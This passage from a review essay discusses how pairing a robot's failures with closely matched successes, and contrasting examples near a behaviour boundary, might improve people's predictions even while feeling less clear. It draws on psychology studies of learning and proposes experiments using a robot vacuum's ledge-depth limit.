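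When everyone then compared the two robots, they found the robot's goal and the cause of its failure clearer with the acted attempt, and rated that robot more trustworthy and a better teammate. The statements they rated named the real goal and cause, so the ratings partly reflect how well the motion matched an answer people already had. Still, both accuracy and ratings improved when the robot made its failure easier to interpret. Negative examples may therefore feel clearer when people can tell what went wrong.

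Kwon and colleagues compared two ways of showing the same failure, and neither shows the robot's limit. Someone who watches the robot strain to lift a 3 kg pot learns that weight is the problem, but the robot's limit could be 2.9 kg or 500 g. To locate the limit, they would also have to see it lift a slightly lighter pot of the same shape.

### Pairing a failure with a close success

In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) describe a program that looks for such a success. They simulated 20,000 attempts to stack one 5 cm cube on another, varying the cubes' colours, the height of the drop and how far off-centre the upper cube was. The program learned from these attempts which variables affect the outcome, and correctly ignored colour. After a failure, it searches for the smallest change in conditions that would raise the predicted chance of success above 80 percent.

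In one case, the robot dropped the cube from 5 cm above the lower one and 1.5 cm off-centre, where the predicted chance of success was 58 percent. Dropping it from between 3.2 and 4.5 cm would have raised that to 91 percent, so the program's explanation was that the robot had stacked the cube too high. Moving the cube closer to the centre would also have worked, but the program gives only the first solution it finds. A failure can therefore have several close successes, each showing a different part of the boundary between success and failure.

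The explanation also leaves out the numbers, so a user who reads "too high" knows to lower the cube but not how far. Numbers from the simulation might still mislead, because real robots started to fail at lower drops than it predicted, at around 2 or 3.5 cm. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did not test whether the explanations helped people.

Pairing a failure with a success in the same conditions would not show users where the robot's limit is. In some of the videos for *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), a robot fails to pick up a bottle, for example by pushing it with a closed gripper, and then immediately succeeds. If only the outcome changed between the attempts, the pair shows that the robot is inconsistent, but not which conditions it can handle.

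This inconsistency makes a robot's limits harder to show than the vacuum's ledges. At a 58 percent chance of success, the cube will often stay on, and at 91 percent it will sometimes fall, so one video at each height could easily show the opposite of what usually happens. Success rates under two closely matched conditions would be more reliable, but an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 58 and 91 percent requires roughly 25 to 30 attempts at each height.

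The soup and tea tasks in Sheidlower and colleagues' study come close to such a pair. The same model succeeded in four out of five attempts with the soup and one out of five with the tea. But even if the two tasks were equally difficult, a gap at least that large could occur by chance up to about 11 percent of the time. The objects also go in different places, the soup in the refrigerator and the tea on its door, so a user who saw both results could not tell whether the robot has trouble with bottles or with refrigerator doors.

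## Why contrasts might sharpen prediction and feel less clear

Two psychological theories help explain why a closely matched pair teaches people more than a pair like the soup and tea tasks, which differ in more than one way. Neither explains why close matches might feel less clear. There are at least five possible reasons, and most of the evidence on them comes from outside robotics.

### What people learn from a comparison

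Variation theory describes how people learn which features of a thing matter. Booth and colleagues, who applied it to robots, distinguish an aspect, such as colour, from a feature, which is one value of that aspect, such as red. An aspect is critical if nobody can understand the concept without it. For the vacuum at a ledge, depth is critical and floor colour is not. According to the theory, people notice a critical aspect only if they see it vary, and they learn best if they see variation in a fixed order:

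1. Repetition: nothing changes. The vacuum meets the same ledge several times and backs away each time.
2. Contrast: only the aspect in question changes. The vacuum crosses a 2.9 cm ledge and backs away from a 3.1 cm one, on the same floor and in the same light.
3. Generalization: that aspect stays fixed while the others change. The vacuum backs away from 3.1 cm ledges of wood, tile and carpet, by day and by night.
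4. Fusion: everything changes at once, as it does in an ordinary home.

Most owners start with fusion, so they have to use the same few observations to work out whether the vacuum is consistent and whether depth, the floor or the light affects its behaviour.

Booth and colleagues found examples of each step in the 35 papers they reviewed, but no paper followed the whole sequence. Dragan and Srinivasa, for instance, showed people a robot arm reaching for various goals, which is generalization without contrast. People became better at predicting the arm's movements, but by less than the researchers had expected. Booth and colleagues suggest that people might have learned more if they had first seen how the arm would move under other policies.

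That is still a hypothesis. The evidence for variation theory comes mainly from classrooms, where teachers have used it to teach subjects such as vocabulary, chemistry and Chinese characters. The theory also doesn't specify which aspects of a robot's behaviour to vary, and Booth and colleagues expect that designers will have to experiment a lot to find out.

The other theory concerns structural alignment, which means matching up the parts of two things to compare them. Gentner and Markman, in *Structural Alignment in Comparison* (1994), call a difference alignable if it involves parts that correspond. Hotels and motels both charge for rooms, so their prices are an alignable difference. A magazine and a kitten have few corresponding parts, and the only difference one student could give was that you read a magazine but not a kitten.

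Gentner and Markman gave 32 students a sheet with 40 pairs of words, half similar and half dissimilar. The students had five minutes to write down one difference for as many pairs as they could, starting with the easiest. They listed differences for an average of 11.4 similar pairs and only 5.9 dissimilar ones, even though dissimilar things have more differences. Almost all the gap came from alignable differences.

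The similar pairs might simply have caught the students' attention, so the researchers gave another 48 students either only similar pairs or only dissimilar pairs. Students with similar pairs found differences for 18.4 pairs on average, compared with 13.8 for students with dissimilar pairs.

This helps explain why two ledges teach the vacuum's owner more than a floor and a staircase do. The ledges match in every respect but one, so that difference should stand out. However, the students compared things they already knew about, while the owner first has to see the difference.

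If similar pairs make differences easier to find, they should also feel clearer. Booth and colleagues cite a study of geometry lessons in which varied problems took less mental effort than similar ones and led to better performance on new problems. Better learning therefore doesn't have to feel worse, so when it does, that needs a separate explanation.

### Mistaking ease for learning

People often judge how well they have learned something by how easily they took it in. *Familiar Strategies Feel Fluent* describes how this habit, the ease-of-processing heuristic, can mislead them. Some ways of studying, which psychologists call desirable difficulties, take more effort at first but help people remember for longer. Learners who judge by ease may take that effort as a sign that they are learning badly. Similarly, the vacuum's owner might feel surer after seeing the floor and the staircase because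 those examples leave nothing to work out.

The best-known example comes from *Learning Concepts and Categories*, in which Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed 120 students six landscape paintings by each of 12 artists, for three seconds each. They showed the paintings of half the artists one artist at a time and mixed the other artists' paintings together. The students then had to name the artists of new paintings. In the first round of the test, they got 61 percent right for the mixed artists and 35 percent for the grouped ones.

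Of the 120 students, 78 percent did better with the mixed artists. But when asked afterwards which arrangement had helped them more, 78 percent said that grouping was at least as good, even though they had seen the correct answer after every question. When the researchers asked 28 of them whether each artist's work had been grouped or mixed, they did little better than guessing for the grouped artists. Kornell and Bjork conclude that the students judged by how studying had felt, not by their test results.

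Mixing the artists created contrasts, but it also spread each artist's paintings out over time. In a later experiment with three of the artists, other researchers spread out one artist's paintings by putting unrelated cartoons between them. That did not help, but mixing the artists did, so the benefit seems to come from the contrast.

The paintings were not near misses, though, and another of Kornell and Bjork's experiments gives less support to the idea that contrasts sharpen a boundary. In it, 80 students had to tell new paintings by the artists they had studied from lookalikes by other artists. They recognised 77 percent of the genuine paintings when they had studied the artists mixed together and 67 percent when they had studied paintings grouped by artist. But they wrongly accepted about as many lookalikes either way, and near misses are supposed to prevent that mistake.

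Kornell and Bjork also didn't measure how easy each arrangement felt. People may simply believe that grouping works better. In a survey that described one professor who used grouping and another who used mixing, only 16 percent of students and 13 percent of instructors, none of whom had tried either method, rated mixing as more effective.

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty et al., 2019) found a similar conflict between feelings and results in two Harvard physics courses. For one class, some of the 149 students heard a lecture while the others tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The students swapped methods for the next class. After group work, they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower than after a lecture, but scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a test.

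The handouts and solutions were identical, so the content can't explain the difference. Students who thought the instructor had taught effectively reported learning more, and once the researchers allowed for this, the type of class no longer made a significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. The researchers concluded from interviews that students took "effective" to mean clear, organised and smooth, which fits the idea that people mistake ease for learning. But someone who thinks a class was taught effectively will probably also say they learned a lot from it, so this is weak evidence about what caused the ratings.

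The result doesn't hold everywhere. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* reports a similar trial in which students felt they had learned more from the active class. The researchers suggest that people at a later stage of education may be better at judging their own learning. Deslauriers and colleagues also found that students who already knew more physics gave ratings that matched their test scores more closely, which fits this explanation. If the same is true of people learning about robots, an experienced supervisor's ratings would be more informative than a new owner's.

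### Contradicted beliefs and exposed ignorance

A contrast may also feel confusing because it contradicts what someone believes, which is how Narayan explained the ratings in her study. If so, contrasts should confuse only people who held the wrong belief.

Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, describe an experiment by Cai and colleagues that may show this effect. 1,150 people drew everyday objects for a program to identify. When the program got a drawing wrong, people rated their understanding of the program higher if they saw other people's drawings of the same object, but not if they saw similar drawings of different objects. Cai and colleagues thought these contrasting drawings might have surprised people. However, people could see drawings from three different categories at once, which may have been too much to take in.

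A contrast may also make people notice a gap that was already in their understanding. The vacuum's owner was wrong about ledges between 3 and 10 cm all along and had no reason to notice. The best evidence for this explanation comes from research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how fully they can explain how things work.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question about each mechanism and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

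Trying to explain a zip doesn't make anyone understand it less, so the lower ratings were probably more accurate. But later experiments cast doubt on whether people had discovered particular gaps in their knowledge, because after trying to explain how a zip works, they also lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. Similarly, an owner surprised by what the vacuum does at a ledge might feel less sure how it finds its charger, although its behaviour at the ledge gives no information about that.

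Lower confidence doesn't always match accuracy better either. Suppose the owner is 95 percent sure of each prediction but right only 86 percent of the time, so she is overconfident by 9 points. The pair of ledges would raise her accuracy to at least 99.8 percent. If her confidence then fell to 85 percent, she would be underconfident by about 15 points. A drop in confidence is an improvement only if it brings confidence closer to accuracy, as it can when a lesson reveals a gap in someone's knowledge without filling it.

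Glasgow and colleagues compared people's confidence with their accuracy in their study of the baseball classifier. At any given level of confidence, people who saw neighbouring images were right more often than people who did not. But confidence was about equally good at distinguishing right predictions from wrong ones in both groups, so the neighbouring images did not clearly help people recognise which of their predictions to doubt.

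### Extra material, unclear images and unsuitable questions

Some contrasts feel unclear because of how researchers present them. Huber and colleagues' altered game images had visual flaws and gave people more to look at, and some of Lee and colleagues' participants mistook two matched scenes for the same one. In such cases the low ratings may be fair criticism of the material, and better material might raise them.

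A boundary example can also look odd because it is a poor example of either category. People seem to avoid such examples when they make their own. Delaney and colleagues gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misread. A student might, for example, have to edit a 5 so that the network stopped reading it as a 3. Four programs also generated altered versions of the same digits.

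The students changed the images much more than three of the programs did, and their digits were closer to typical examples of the right number. The network's average confidence score was also higher for the students' digits, at 0.94 compared with at most 0.66 for any of the programs, which suggests they were further from the boundary. The researchers had told half the students to make the smallest changes they could. These students changed the images less than the others did, but still more than the programs designed to make small changes.

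A pilot study with five people used quick drawings of objects. When the network misclassified a helicopter as a mushroom, people added rotor blades, while the programs made hard-to-see changes to a few pixels.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations based on typical examples to ones near the boundary. But the students were making examples, not choosing between explanations. They were asked to help the network read the digit, so drawing a clear 5 made sense, and they couldn't find out where the network's answer changed. Delaney and colleagues also averaged all the students' versions of each digit before comparing them with the programs' versions. Averaging can't have increased the distance from the original image, but it may have made the digits look more typical.

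Even if people do prefer clear examples, they may learn more from small changes, as players seemed to in Kuhl and colleagues' game.

The fifth explanation is that some rating scales don't measure understanding. Huber and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were, and someone can understand an explanation but be dissatisfied because it is ugly or tiring. Questions about understanding can also be ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that people who ask how a device works often mean how to operate it. An owner who can start, charge and empty the vacuum might reasonably say that she understands it. After seeing the two ledges, she might think the same question is asking when the vacuum turns back, and give a lower rating although she has learned something.

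### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once, and existing results often fit more than one. When Deslauriers and colleagues interviewed 17 students, 14 mentioned frustration and confusion in the active classes. Those feelings could have come from the effort involved or from discovering how little they knew.

Researchers could test the explanations with the vacuum. One group would watch it at the floor and the staircase, and another would watch it at the two ledges. Everyone would then rate their understanding and predict what the vacuum would do at new ledges. Each explanation needs its own addition to this design:

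| Possible reason for lower ratings | Addition to the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People mistake ease for learning | Show the ledges in sharp or slightly blurred film, with the depths printed on both | Blurring lowers ratings, even among people whose beliefs were right, but does not affect predictions |
| The pair contradicts a belief | Lead some people to expect a limit of 3 cm and others a limit of 10 cm | Only those who expected 10 cm give the ledges lower ratings |
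| The pair exposes ignorance | Ask some people to state the exact limit before they see any examples | Their ratings fall at that point, and seeing the ledges causes no further fall |
| The material is excessive or poor | Match the clips for number, length and picture quality | The two groups' ratings no longer differ |
| The scale measures something else | Ask separately about satisfaction and about predicting the vacuum's behaviour | Only satisfaction is lower after the ledges |

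If the pair shows people gaps in their understanding, they should also lower their estimate of how well they understood the vacuum beforehand. Asking for that estimate would help to distinguish people who feel they have learned nothing from those who realise they used to know less than they thought.

These experiments would need more people than many of the robot studies had. They would need about 50 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in ratings as large as the one in the physics courses. Testing whether such a fall occurs only among people with the wrong belief would require about 100 in each of four groups. Researchers would also have to assign the beliefs at random, because people who guess the right limit may already know more about robots.

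### When difficulty doesn't help

Difficulty can make a lesson feel worse without improving it. Deslauriers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. People who saw the worse lecture thought they would remember less, but they remembered as much as the others.

Mixing categories doesn't always help either. Kornell and Bjork describe a 1956 study by Kurtz and Hovland in which people learned categories of simple drawings, such as those with a circle near the top. People did better on a later memory test when the drawings were grouped by category. The vacuum's depth limit is more like a rule about where a circle goes than like a painter's style, so the results with paintings may not carry over to simple robot policies.

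Closely related examples can make people worse at a task they already do well. In Glasgow and colleagues' study, people first judged for themselves whether each picture was about baseball. Those who never saw neighbouring images were right 98 percent of the time. Those who did were right 99 percent of the time before the neighbours appeared and 92 to 93 percent afterwards. For one picture, only 56 percent of them were right, compared with 99 percent of those who saw it alone. A supervisor has to know the right answer as well as predict the machine's, so an explanation that improves their predictions but makes their own judgement worse may not help.

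A teacher should not take low ratings as a sign of hidden progress either. *Cognitive Load and Challenges in Self-regulation* summarises a meta-analysis by David and colleagues, who found that people tended to judge their learning as worse when it took more effort. But these judgements were also strongly related to how much people had learned. One person in Glasgow and colleagues' study, who wrote that "the only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion", was among the poorer predictors.

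### When to show examples near the boundary

Variation theory puts contrast before generalization. But Young and colleagues' algorithm never has to backtrack if all the positive examples come first, and Khan and colleagues' model favours extreme examples before ones near the boundary.

The advice from variation theory is partly compatible with that of Khan and colleagues, because two examples can differ in only one aspect and still be far apart. An owner who doesn't know why the vacuum turns back could first see it cross a 1 cm ledge and turn back at an 18 cm one, on the same floor and in the same light. The difference would be hard to miss and would show that depth matters. The ledges of 2.9 and 3.1 cm would then show where the limit is. Young and colleagues' order is harder to apply to people, since their algorithm keeps every example and a person might forget some.

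*How to Understand Your Robot*, a shorter paper by Booth, Sharma and colleagues on the same theories, adds that the right order depends on what the learner already notices. Someone who has picked out the relevant feature can often go straight to generalization, but someone who hasn't should see a contrast first. By this reasoning, an owner who already knows that depth matters could start with the narrow pair. The paper also notes that people still learn when teachers ignore the order, though less effectively.

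The closest evidence from robotics comes from Bajcsy and colleagues, who built a robot that learned from people physically correcting its movements. The robot learned better when it treated each correction as about one feature than when it updated everything at once. Booth and colleagues expect people to benefit from single changes too, but the experiment with the robot did not test what people learned about it.

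It is also unclear whether beginners should spend longer on typical examples. Narayan suggested that novices should see only correct behaviour. But Booth and colleagues cite a study of statistics problems in which varied examples helped most when students knew little mathematics. Those examples changed superficial details and kept the underlying problem the same, so the study shows that beginners can benefit from generalization, but not that they are ready for near misses.

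The best order may depend on when people are tested. In some experiments on learning categories, people did better during study when the examples were grouped, but mixed examples led to better results on a later test with new examples. To test this with robots, researchers could show two groups of people the floor, the staircase and the two ledges, with the ledges first for one group and last for the other. Both groups would then predict what the vacuum does at ledges around 3 cm, immediately and again a week later. They would have seen the same evidence, so any difference in their predictions would come from the order.
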